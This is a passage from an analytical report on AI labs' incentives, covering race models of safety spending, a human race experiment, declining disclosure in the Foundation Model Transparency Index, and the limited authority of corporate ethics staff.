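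Los Andes could count loans and see whether borrowers repaid them. Safety is harder to measure, but a lab could track how often it finished its planned tests before a release, how many serious faults it fixed, and how often a test result changed a decision. If bonuses depend on sales and none of these measures affects anyone's pay, the lab is relying on its staff's goodwill to keep safety a priority.

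### Where the comparison with AI fails

Los Andes could accept slow growth while it trained its staff. A frontier lab that did the same might soon fall behind the frontier, because its rivals would keep adding compute. Fast growth also brings in new people before earlier recruits have absorbed the culture, and it favours hiring experts who already have strong professional habits, as BancoSol did.

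Older organisations had longer to correct their mistakes. BancoSol opened in 1992, and Caballero, Melgarejo and Ogliastri's *Banco Solidario S.A* describes a recovery strategy that ran from 2000 to 2004. The gap between the bank's opening and the start of its recovery is longer than the period from GPT-2's announcement to the end of 2026. If an AI lab took as long to settle its internal conflicts, it would long since have replaced the models they concerned.

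Labs also combine three motives, while the banks had two, but this need not make labs less stable. *The U-shaped Effect of Logic Multiplicity on Organizational Performance* reports that among 336 California hospitals, adding more logics at first hurt performance and then improved it. But a hospital can perform well overall while one of its purposes fades, so the finding gives little reassurance that a lab's safety motive in particular would last.

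Microfinance banks and AI labs differ most in who bears the harm when they fail. A microfinance bank's customers are also the people it exists to help, so another sound loan serves both of its purposes. AI safety research mostly protects people who are not the lab's customers, and more sales can increase the risk to them. If a small bank fails at either purpose, the damage falls mainly on its borrowers, savers and investors, and other banks can learn from the failure. People outside an AI lab could suffer far more from a single failure, so trial and error is a poor way to find out which structures work.

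## When does competition make a lab spend less on safety?

An AI lab that rewards its staff for releasing models can weaken its safety work even if it has no rivals, because people do more of what they are rewarded for. IBM's scientists, for example, filed many more patents after the company began to count patents in their performance ratings. Rivals add a second pressure, because a lab that pauses to test a model may lose customers or its technical lead. Economic models differ on whether this pressure reduces safety at all, mainly because they use different assumptions about what the winner gains and who pays for an accident.

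### Rewards inside one company

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why an employer may do better to pay a flat salary than to reward good results. Most jobs involve several tasks, and employers can measure some of them much better than others. A bonus for a measurable task makes people work harder on it, but also draws their attention away from the other tasks. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time on creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't cover. One teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

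A lab can easily count its releases, users and revenue, but not the accidents that its safety work prevented. Suppose an engineer divides the week between preparing a new model for release and testing it for dangerous faults. An hour of release work is worth $100 to the lab and an hour of testing $150, but nobody can measure how well the engineer tests. The lab introduces a bonus for release work, and the engineer spends ten more hours a week on the release and, with less time and energy left, five fewer on testing. The lab gains $1,000 and loses $750, so it benefits only if the extra work costs it less than $250. Its managers see the $1,000 gain immediately, but they may not notice the $750 loss until a fault causes harm, and perhaps not even then.

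In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the best bonus equals the value of the release work minus the value of the testing it displaces, leaving aside employees' dislike of uncertain pay. Here an hour of release work is worth $100 and an hour of testing is worth $150. Each extra hour on the release displaces half an hour of testing, so the best bonus is $100 minus $75, or $25 an hour. A company that overlooked the lost testing would set the bonus at $100. If an hour of testing were worth $200, the best bonus would be zero.

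Each kind of work can also make the other easier. If a good set of automated tests makes the next release easier to prepare, then rewarding releases encourages testing as well. At the other extreme, an hour on either task takes the employee the same effort. Even a tiny bonus then leads the employee to put all their effort into the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract in this case has no bonus. They assume that people on a flat salary will still do a reasonable amount of work and divide their time as the employer asks. A lab can probably rely on this if it has hired people who care about safety.

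Strong rewards do less damage when people own what they might neglect. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where owners of franchised restaurants kept at least 90% of extra sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus for sales or profit. A franchise owner who lets the restaurant decline loses money later, but a salaried manager may not. Similarly, shares in a lab give its employees a reason to protect its long-term value. But an accident that hurts strangers reduces that value only if customers leave, a court awards damages or a regulator intervenes.

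Another remedy is to separate the jobs. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer with two identical workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and reward their results strongly, and give the other the tasks that are hardest to measure and reward their results weakly. This is an argument for a separate safety team whose pay doesn't depend on sales. But a separate team can't do all the work that requires care. A factory worker paid by the piece can always trade quality for speed, and a researcher training an AI system must decide whether to investigate an odd result or carry on. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also leaves out the resentment that divided the bankers and social workers at BancoSol, and what happens when the safety team wants to delay a release and the product team refuses.

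A company can reduce its staff's bonuses, but it has much less control over how much the market rewards being first.

### A race for a single prize

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

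A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. Every team gets 0 in a disaster. At *e* = 0, a team does not mind who wins, while at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level depends on whether the team in second place would rather lose or take a bigger risk. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. A follower that accepts defeat gets 1 − *e* if the leader's AI works and nothing otherwise, so its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). To win, it must make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. The follower will overtake if

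*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues write this as min(1, Δ/*e*).

For example, if the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The follower expects a payoff of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it accepts defeat, and no more than 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it overtakes, so it has no reason to try. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower would expect 0.3 from losing and almost 0.4 from winning, so it would overtake. With enmity of 1, the follower gets nothing from losing and will accept any risk short of certain disaster. The leader must cut its safety to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%.

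| Lead | Leader's safety, *e* = 0.25 | Leader's safety, *e* = 0.5 | Leader's safety, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but the calculation uses only the follower's, so even a well-intentioned leader must cut its safety if a close rival hates to lose. The argument that a careful lab should lead the field is therefore much stronger when its lead is large. The formula also describes the leader's best case. When enmity is below 1, less safe outcomes can be stable too, if the follower takes so few precautions that it would regret winning.

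### Why knowing more can be dangerous

In the full model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is large, capability usually decides the race, and skimping on safety gains a team little. If µ is close to zero, teams take hardly any precautions. Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. When µ = 2 and enmity is 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

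| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing gains little from a small cut in safety. The cut changes who wins only if the teams are almost level, but it adds to the danger whenever the team wins. With two teams in this example, the gain never outweighs the added danger, so both choose complete safety.

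Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak. But the stronger team wins, so the danger is high only if every team is weak. When everyone's capability is public, two very strong teams can find they are nearly level, and the leader then has to cut safety to stay in front.

Disaster is sometimes more likely when teams know only their own capability than when everyone's capability is public. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when all capabilities are public. It is lowest, at 50%, when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. More teams usually mean more danger, but they can mean less when capability matters a great deal and teams know only their own, because the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

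These results come from a race in which each team chooses its safety level once, but real labs choose repeatedly and can respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximising firms that can pause, race or choose any speed in between at every moment, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. When the firms are tied, they race if their technology is too far ahead of safety knowledge, and otherwise both pause. Under a further condition on how they value future profits, racing forever is the only stable outcome from a tie. In one version of the model, the firms may still race even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as their technology can.

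Secrecy is harmful in this setting. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. A firm has good reason to hold back only if it can tell that its rival is holding back too. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have no chance to develop an understanding that they will all hold back, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is. Armstrong and colleagues still warn that secrecy may get in the way of trust.

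The effect of competition on safety spending therefore depends on which facts labs learn about each other. A lab has more reason for restraint if it learns that a rival has paused, and less if it learns that the rival is close behind. A single set of published test scores can provide evidence of both.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also distinguishes three reasons for a lab to race: it values profits now over profits later, some of the harm would fall on others, and it wants to win the prize before its rivals do. Removing the rivals would eliminate only the third reason. The lab could still be impatient and ignore harm to the public, so removing competition would not be enough to make it safe.

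### Competition that rewards safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that competition can make some companies invest more in safety. The model has one AI provider and several "downstream" firms that build its AI into their own products. In Tsoy's example, the downstream firms are travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

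The provider first decides how much safety training to give its model. It then negotiates a fee with each firm, and the firms add their own safety training before competing for customers. Extra safety training prevents accidents, which lowers a firm's costs and lets it sell more. Some of those sales are taken from rivals, which benefits the firm but not the industry as a whole, so each firm invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

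Tsoy's formulas can show how large this effect might be. Suppose the firms' products are halfway between unrelated and identical, and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. If there are two firms and they do some of the safety work themselves, each ends up with about 15% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit. With five firms, the excess is about 53%.

In the same example, though, each firm in the five-firm market has about 17% less safety data than each firm in the two-firm market, because it sells less and so saves less money by preventing accidents. Adding rivals therefore does not make the products safer. The excess grows only because the amount that would maximise the industry's profit falls even faster. That amount is also a low standard, because the five firms exceed it and still invest slightly less than would maximise profits and consumers' benefits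 together, even before counting any harm that accidents do to consumers.

The provider in this model is a frontier lab, and it may invest too little in safety training because the training helps every customer but the lab's fees recover only part of the benefit. Suppose the provider and each customer have equal bargaining power, customers pay by subscription, and the usefulness of the provider's safety data grows with the square root of the amount. If the customers also do some safety work, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit. The customers would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each negotiates alone.

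Tsoy also considers competition between AI providers. As long as customers find it costly to switch, this competition lowers fees but doesn't change the amount of safety work. The finding that competition encourages safety therefore applies to the companies that buy AI, and gives no reason to expect competition between frontier labs to make the labs more careful.

Making the provider legally responsible for accidents may not increase safety investment much. If the law moves part of an existing cost from customers to the provider, the provider passes it back through higher fees and nobody changes how much they invest. A new penalty, for harm that no company currently pays for, can increase safety if extra training would prevent most of that harm. If training would prevent little of it, the penalty mainly makes AI less profitable, and safety investment may fall.

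### Why the models disagree

The race model and Tsoy's model differ on four main points.

| | Armstrong and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of safety | Slower progress | Money |
| Reward for doing better than rivals | The whole prize | Some extra sales |
| Who bears the cost of an accident | Everyone | The firm that uses the AI |
| Size of the harm | Total disaster | Lost reputation or a fine |

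In the race model, safety is a handicap because precautions slow a team down, while a disaster hurts careful and careless teams alike. For Tsoy's downstream firms, safety is an advantage because having fewer accidents lowers their costs. Tsoy assumes that extra safety training never makes a model less useful, and leaves out catastrophic risks and AI good enough to drive rivals out of business. These assumptions are reasonable for a travel agency's chatbot, but poor for a frontier model that might help someone build a weapon.

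Frontier labs face competitive pressure both to spend more on safety and to spend less, because customers reward reliability far more than protection for third parties. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that competition need not reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. But Bengio and colleagues warn that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may put themselves at a disadvantage, and that they can lose market share by delaying a release for testing.

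A lab's total safety budget is therefore a poor measure of the effect of competition. The lab could hire hundreds of people to stop its chatbot from embarrassing paying customers while allowing less time to test for catastrophic misuse. It would then spend more on safety, as expected from Tsoy's model for ordinary faults, but be less protected against the worst outcomes, as expected from the race model. To distinguish these effects, an outsider would need to know what the lab spent the money on and how long it was prepared to wait for results.

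How much the leading lab stands to win is also uncertain. Several labs sell competing models, which looks more like Tsoy's market than a race with one winner. But if a lab expects AI to speed up its own research so much that a short lead becomes permanent, it will behave as if only one lab can win, even if that expectation is wrong.

### An experiment with competing players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338. Each played a company in a technology race against one other person. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing what the other would do.

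A Safe move took a player one step forward, and an Unsafe move one and a half. The players also earned points in each round:

| Player's move | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner or tied player could suffer a "setback" and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a cap of 60%, a winner who played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

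Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting their data, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely with a cap of 90% than with one of 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often they played Unsafe, but it did not.

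The rules of the game may explain why the higher cap made so little difference. If two people play Safe for nine rounds, they tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them plays Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step and earns 110.4 points, with a small risk of losing them. After allowing for that risk, the expected payoff is about 103 points with a 60% cap and 99 with a 90% cap, so in both groups a single Unsafe move against a Safe rival earns far more on average than the 59 points from a tie.

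The researchers added the 10% cap after seeing that players were not behaving as the original model predicted. Players in this group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a statistically significant difference from the other two groups. This suggests that people respond to a large enough change in their own risk. However, about 69% of the players in the 10% group were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group, and the researchers collected most of the data months apart. After the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the difference between the caps was no longer significant.

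The headline findings are exploratory, because the researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The coefficient in the fullest version of the analysis was 0.607, so the odds were about 1.8 times as high. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the rival would have a chance of about 65% after an Unsafe one. This estimate is for players who had just played Safe themselves and were in an average position in the race.

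Another analysis, planned in advance, allows for some pairs playing Unsafe more often than others, and it gives a weaker result. The odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.3 times higher after a rival's Unsafe move, and the estimate narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent reaction to rivals may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and disappeared when the analysis did not account for players' first moves. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

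### From players to companies

The experiment can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every player had a rival and the prize never changed. The researchers varied the danger to the player instead. To test the effect of competition, they would need a group who played alone, or groups with larger and smaller prizes.

The game also leaves out the people AI safety is mostly meant to protect. A setback affected only the player who suffered it, who lost a few pounds at most. In a real race, much of the harm could fall on outsiders. This could make decision-makers more careful, because they would not want to hurt anyone, or less careful, because others would suffer the harm. The experiment does not indicate which is more likely.

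Companies differ from these players in ways that could make them either safer or more reckless. Players had two minutes to make each choice and could not speak to their rival, whereas a lab can take advice, make public promises and negotiate with competitors, and its managers know they will face the same rivals next year. But those managers also answer to investors who may demand speed, and hundreds of employees may own shares whose value depends on it. The choice of players also matters. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with AI language models instead of people, and the models followed more extreme strategies.

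The study still shows that the mechanism is plausible. Ordinary people with very little at stake seem to become less careful when they see a rival take risks, and those who liked gambling were no more likely to react this way. If managers behave the same way, replacing a bold chief executive with a cautious one might change less than expected. But one game is limited evidence for that, especially as the researchers measured attitudes to risk with a single choice between six gambles.

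Labs' own records would provide a better test. An outsider could use them to check whether a lab tests its models for less time just after a rival's surprise release than at quieter times. Changes in companies' safety rules would be harder to interpret, because rivals may change their rules at the same time for a shared reason, such as a new law or better tests. Single cases are harder still. OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 after others had built similar models, and it may have done so because of competition or because it judged that withholding the model no longer did much good.

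## Do labs publish less as commercial stakes rise?

Frontier labs now disclose less about how they build their largest models than they did a few years ago. It is harder to tell whether they publish less research overall, because a lab can publish dozens of papers while keeping its most valuable results secret, or publish as much as before but on different subjects. The number of papers, their subjects and the facts disclosed about models therefore need separate measures.

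The commercial stakes have risen. By December 2025, seven established AI companies, including Google and Meta, made up more than 35% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

### How many papers companies publish

Companies still publish many AI papers. Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI publications worldwide in 2024 and attributed 11.5% of them, or nearly 30,000, to industry and 68.1% to universities. The industry figure covers every kind of company, so it can't show whether the few frontier labs have cut back. Companies now build nearly all notable models, so their share of papers is also a poor measure of their share of the technology.

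For about a decade, technology companies attracted academics with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. In February 2024, Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that the release of ChatGPT had led the top AI companies to ask employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing. The article is evidence of what managers wanted, but it does not show how many papers they stopped.

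Counting papers also misses other ways of publishing. A July 2026 study on the preprint server bioRxiv counted papers and preprints from AI startups worth more than $1 billion, but not blog posts, code or model weights (the trained parameters that let other people run a model). A startup with no papers may therefore still have released a working model.

A steady publication count can also mislead, because an AI lab could publish small results and withhold important ones. The American companies that retreated from science after 1980 reduced their publishing most in leading journals. Even a long technical report on a new model may reveal little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that such reports generally leave out essential facts about the model, such as its size and architecture.

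### What labs disclose about their models

The Foundation Model Transparency Index assesses companies that build general-purpose AI models. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have carried it out three times. A company earns one point for each of 100 items it adequately discloses. In the 2025 edition, 34 items cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and compute, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and what happens as a result. Two researchers score each item separately, and companies can dispute the results.

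The index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.7 in 2025. Much of the latest fall comes from changes in the index rather than from labs suddenly becoming more secretive.

The 2025 edition covered 13 companies, including four newcomers: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. The newcomers averaged about 22 points, while the nine companies that the researchers had also scored in 2024 averaged about 49. Seven of those nine scored lower than the year before, but IBM rose by 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose by 16.

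The researchers also rewrote most of the criteria. Of the 100 items, only nine stayed the same, 55 were new and the rest were revised. Some became harder to meet. A company could once earn a point for a vague account of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Other items became easier. For example, companies had to name only their five largest sources of each type of data, rather than all of them.

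How the researchers gathered information also matters. In 2023 they used only public information. In 2024 the companies wrote their own reports, each disclosing new information on an average of 16.6 items. In 2025 seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, which scored about half as much on average. A company that writes its own report can add facts that outsiders would never find, but a company that declines to write one may also be more secretive. Anthropic wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which may explain some or all of its five-point fall.

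Six companies appear in all three editions. One of them, the Israeli company AI21 Labs, rose from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025. The table shows the other five.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 38 | 50 | 38 |

Wan and colleagues also give lower 2025 scores for Anthropic (43) and Meta (28) in one passage, but only the scores in the table are consistent with the overall average they report.

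The average score of these five companies barely changed, but only because Amazon improved from a very low score. The average of the other four fell from 44.5 to about 38. Meta, whose FAIR lab had once recruited scientists with a promise of openness, fell from the highest score in the table to the lowest. OpenAI fell from second to fourth. Stricter criteria could explain a general fall, but they explain less convincingly why Meta and OpenAI fell so much further than Google.

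Some companies have withheld information that they disclosed a year earlier, which is the clearest evidence of growing secrecy. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported training its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. In 2025 it gave no figure, though its overall score was still high. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta gave the type and number of its chips in 2024, but only the type and the total hours of use in 2025. These are selected examples, so they show that some companies stopped disclosing information but not how common this was.

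Stanford HAI reached a similar conclusion from different records. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, training data size and training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. OpenAI had published the parameter count and training data size for GPT-2, even while it withheld the full model. Open-source training code has also become rarer. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as without any code, but in 2025 only four of 95 had open-source training code.

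Missing figures can mislead anyone who studies the industry. The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, probably because the labs with the largest models no longer report their size rather than because models have stopped growing. Researchers can still estimate training compute from hardware and other clues, and those estimates have continued to rise.

### What the research is about

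A lab that hides how it built a model may still publish a lot about safety. In the 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed nothing about the compute behind their flagship models, but each earned 80% of the points for describing safeguards. Publishing a safety method usually helps competitors less than publishing a way to train a stronger model, and it can improve a lab's reputation.

The subject of safety research can also shift. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, or about one in eight. They found that corporate research had moved towards testing models before release and away from studying the harms models cause in use. Their project campaigns for more corporate disclosure, so they have a stake in the conclusion.

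Commercial interest is one explanation for this shift. Research on pre-release testing helps a lab sell its product, because the lab needs tests to release a model with confidence. A study of harm to existing customers may lead to bad publicity or a lawsuit, and fixing the harm may mean changing a product that already makes money.

But concern for safety could also be a reason to test models before release. If a model might help someone build a biological weapon, it is far better to find out before the public can use it. Governments and the companies' own safety frameworks also call for such tests. A lab could have moved staff to this work because it was worried about the worst outcomes, and its papers would cover much the same subjects as if its motive were commercial. It may also study everyday harms without publishing the findings.

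University researchers can't easily fill the gap, because the companies hold the records of how people use their models. Companies earned 25% of the available points for usage data in the 2025 index, and none gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. However, Anthropic published an analysis of a million consumer conversations, and Wan and colleagues note that OpenAI has disclosed far more than Anthropic about its products' effects on mental health. Secrecy about usage hinders outside researchers more than secrecy about architecture, because they can test a model they can access but can't observe other people's conversations with it.

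### Advantage, security or legal risk

Companies give several reasons for withholding information. Anthropic gave the same explanation for 27 of the 100 items: the information was proprietary, and the company was protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google worried that details about training data would help people plant harmful material in that data, and that details about compute and architecture would reveal trade secrets. It also argued that exact compute figures could help competitors and "bad actors" work out its methods. Amazon simply acknowledged for 33 items that it did not disclose the information.

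Companies' disclosures are better evidence of their motives than the reasons they offer. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, which help to sell the models. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. This pattern fits either a commercial motive or a fear of lawsuits, because a company that reports a danger may later have to explain why it released the model anyway.

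The case that labs withhold information for commercial advantage is strongest for compute and cost. According to Wan and colleagues, the developers of the models that probably used the most compute are also the most secretive about it. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the cost of building their models. IBM reported a total of $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the main training run. A company with a comparatively small model has less to lose by publishing such figures than a lab that has spent billions on its lead.

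Even so, high stakes do not force companies into secrecy. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources behind its models, while Midjourney and Mistral, which are not among the biggest AI developers, earned none. Commercial motives can also favour openness. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, compared with about 30 for the seven that also sell to consumers. A business that builds a model into its own product takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask how the supplier made the model. Amazon, however, scored only 39 despite selling to businesses.

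Security is a good reason to withhold the weights of a dangerous model, or a method for making one, but it is a poor explanation for much of what companies keep secret. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key facts about the environmental impact of building their models, and it is hard to see how an attacker would use a figure for water consumption. A competitor might estimate compute from an energy figure, but that is a commercial concern. Eight companies, including Anthropic and Google, did describe how they protect their models' weights from theft, so they evidently believed they could disclose some information about their security without undermining it.

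Legal risk matters most for training data. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, one of several copyright cases against AI developers, and a published list of sources could help future plaintiffs. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the size or make-up of their data and gave outsiders no access to it. All 13 published their terms of use, which can help a company defend itself in court. Disclosure is much less risky for a company confident about where its data came from. IBM was the only company to disclose its licensed data sources, and it advertises its models by contrasting them with others "trained on pirated data".

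On this evidence, commercial advantage best explains secrecy about compute, cost and architecture. It probably also contributes to secrecy about training data, but the threat of lawsuits gives even companies without close rivals a reason not to disclose that data. Security explains fewer of the gaps in the index, although it may strongly influence decisions that the index barely covers, such as whether to publish research on dangerous capabilities.

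### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Timing could help distinguish these reasons. A technical secret loses its commercial value once rivals have caught up, so a lab that cares mainly about its lead should be willing to publish details of its old models. A lab that fears misuse should keep a dangerous method secret for as long as it remains dangerous. A lab that fears a lawsuit should keep its data sources secret for as long as someone could sue. Labs sometimes publish internal records, as OpenAI did in November 2026 with its history of pretraining loss. Researchers could check how old such information is and what the lab still withholds.

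Court decisions would also help test why labs withhold their training sources. If a court ruled that companies could train models on copyrighted books without permission, labs would have little legal reason to hide which books they used, but they would still have a commercial one. If they then published their sources, legal risk had probably been the main obstacle.

The European Union's AI Act could help show whether labs withhold details of their training data mainly because they fear disclosing alone or because they fear lawsuits. It requires every developer that offers a model in the EU to publish a summary of its training data, with penalties due from August 2026. No lab therefore has to disclose while its rivals there stay silent, but the summary could still help someone sue. A lab that had worried mainly about disclosing alone might comply in some detail, whereas one worried about lawsuits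 would write the vaguest summary the law allows. The test is imperfect because a lab with unusually good data would still lose an advantage by describing it.

Outsiders could also look at whom a lab will tell in confidence. A lab that wants to keep information from rivals or criminals can still show it to an auditor who agrees not to share it. A lab that fears legal action may refuse even that, since a court might order the auditor to hand it over.

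The most direct evidence is in the labs' own records. Where a company reviews papers before publication, as Google DeepMind does, its files should show which papers reviewers blocked or delayed and the reasons they gave at the time. It would be especially revealing to compare two papers that are equally useful to rivals, one flattering to the company's products and the other embarrassing. If reviewers cleared the first and blocked the second, security and protecting trade secrets would not fully explain the difference.

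### Why Chinese companies release their models

Alibaba and DeepSeek compete with much richer American labs, yet both released the weights of their flagship models in the 2025 index, which suggests that competition doesn't simply make companies more secretive. They still averaged only 29 points. The table compares their shares of the points on six topics with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which did not release their weights.

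| Topic | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of training data | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Compute | 11% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Basic facts about the model | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Risks | 0% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Safeguards | 0% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Usage | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |

The two Chinese companies disclosed more than the two American labs about what they had built, but less about its dangers and how they tried to prevent them. Some of the difference follows automatically from releasing weights, because anyone who downloads them can see a model's size and architecture. Wan and colleagues also warn that some of the index's items may reflect Western ideas of accountability, and that a Chinese company may report to its government in ways the index does not capture.

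Releasing a model's weights can be a sensible way to compete. A company that trails the leaders may struggle to sell access to its model, but it can attract developers by giving the model away and earn money from related services, such as cloud computing. Facebook gained from PyTorch in a similar way. Rivals can study and adapt the released model, but the company keeps the training data and much of its method secret.

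Meta also released its flagship model's weights but scored only 31. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek averaged about 30 points, compared with about 81 for IBM and AI21 Labs, which released weights too. Anyone who took the release of weights as proof of general openness would therefore misjudge three of the best-known companies that release them.

Open release also weakens the argument that security explains secrecy in general. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can't take them back or stop anyone from removing its safeguards. A company that accepts this risk can hardly cite misuse as its main reason for withholding a harmless fact about its data. But it may have judged its own model too weak to be dangerous, and a lab with a stronger model could reasonably decide otherwise.

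If companies release weights mainly because they are behind, they should become less willing to do so as they catch up. Mistral's case alone can't settle whether they do. Between the 2024 and 2025 indexes, its flagship model went from open to closed weights and its overall score fell from 55 to 18. Mistral had not overtaken the American labs, so it may have closed its model because it needed the revenue.

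## How much power do safety and ethics staff have over products?

Interviews at technology companies suggest that safety and ethics staff usually have some influence over products but little authority. They can find a problem, measure it and argue for a fix, but a product manager normally decides whether to make it. A company can publish its safety tests without letting the people who run them change the product. The most detailed interviews date from 2023 or earlier and cover fairness, privacy and harmful content much more than catastrophic misuse.

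### What staff said in the early interviews

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. The ethics workers had generally friendly colleagues but little backing from senior managers, so they had to win over each product team through personal contacts and diplomacy. One of them, referred to as Kate, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product.

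Launch dates, performance targets and reorganisations all limited ethics staff's influence over products. Product teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when a serious change would delay the launch. Companies set targets for revenue or user numbers, but ethics staff struggled to quantify their own results. One intern was asked to find proof that a platform would lose more money by leaving its product unchanged than by making it less engaging, and never saw anyone find it. Reorganisations can also quickly break up the relationships that ethics staff depend on, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

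Ali and colleagues call the result decoupling, which means that a company keeps a formal policy or team but makes its actual decisions without it. Employees may ignore the policy, or they may follow it without doing much to achieve its purpose, as when a company runs every fairness test it promised and then releases the product unchanged. The researchers expected the second kind to be common in AI ethics because the results are hard to measure. They contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of an AI ethics team at their company.

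For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 AI ethics staff at eight companies in the United States between February and July 2023. These staff relied on personal initiative. They ran workshops to make themselves known, started with product teams that were willing to help, and turned successful one-off tests into tools that any team could use. This worked better for measuring problems than for fixing them. One team got its fairness measure into the system its company used to compare product versions, but could not make product teams act on the results.

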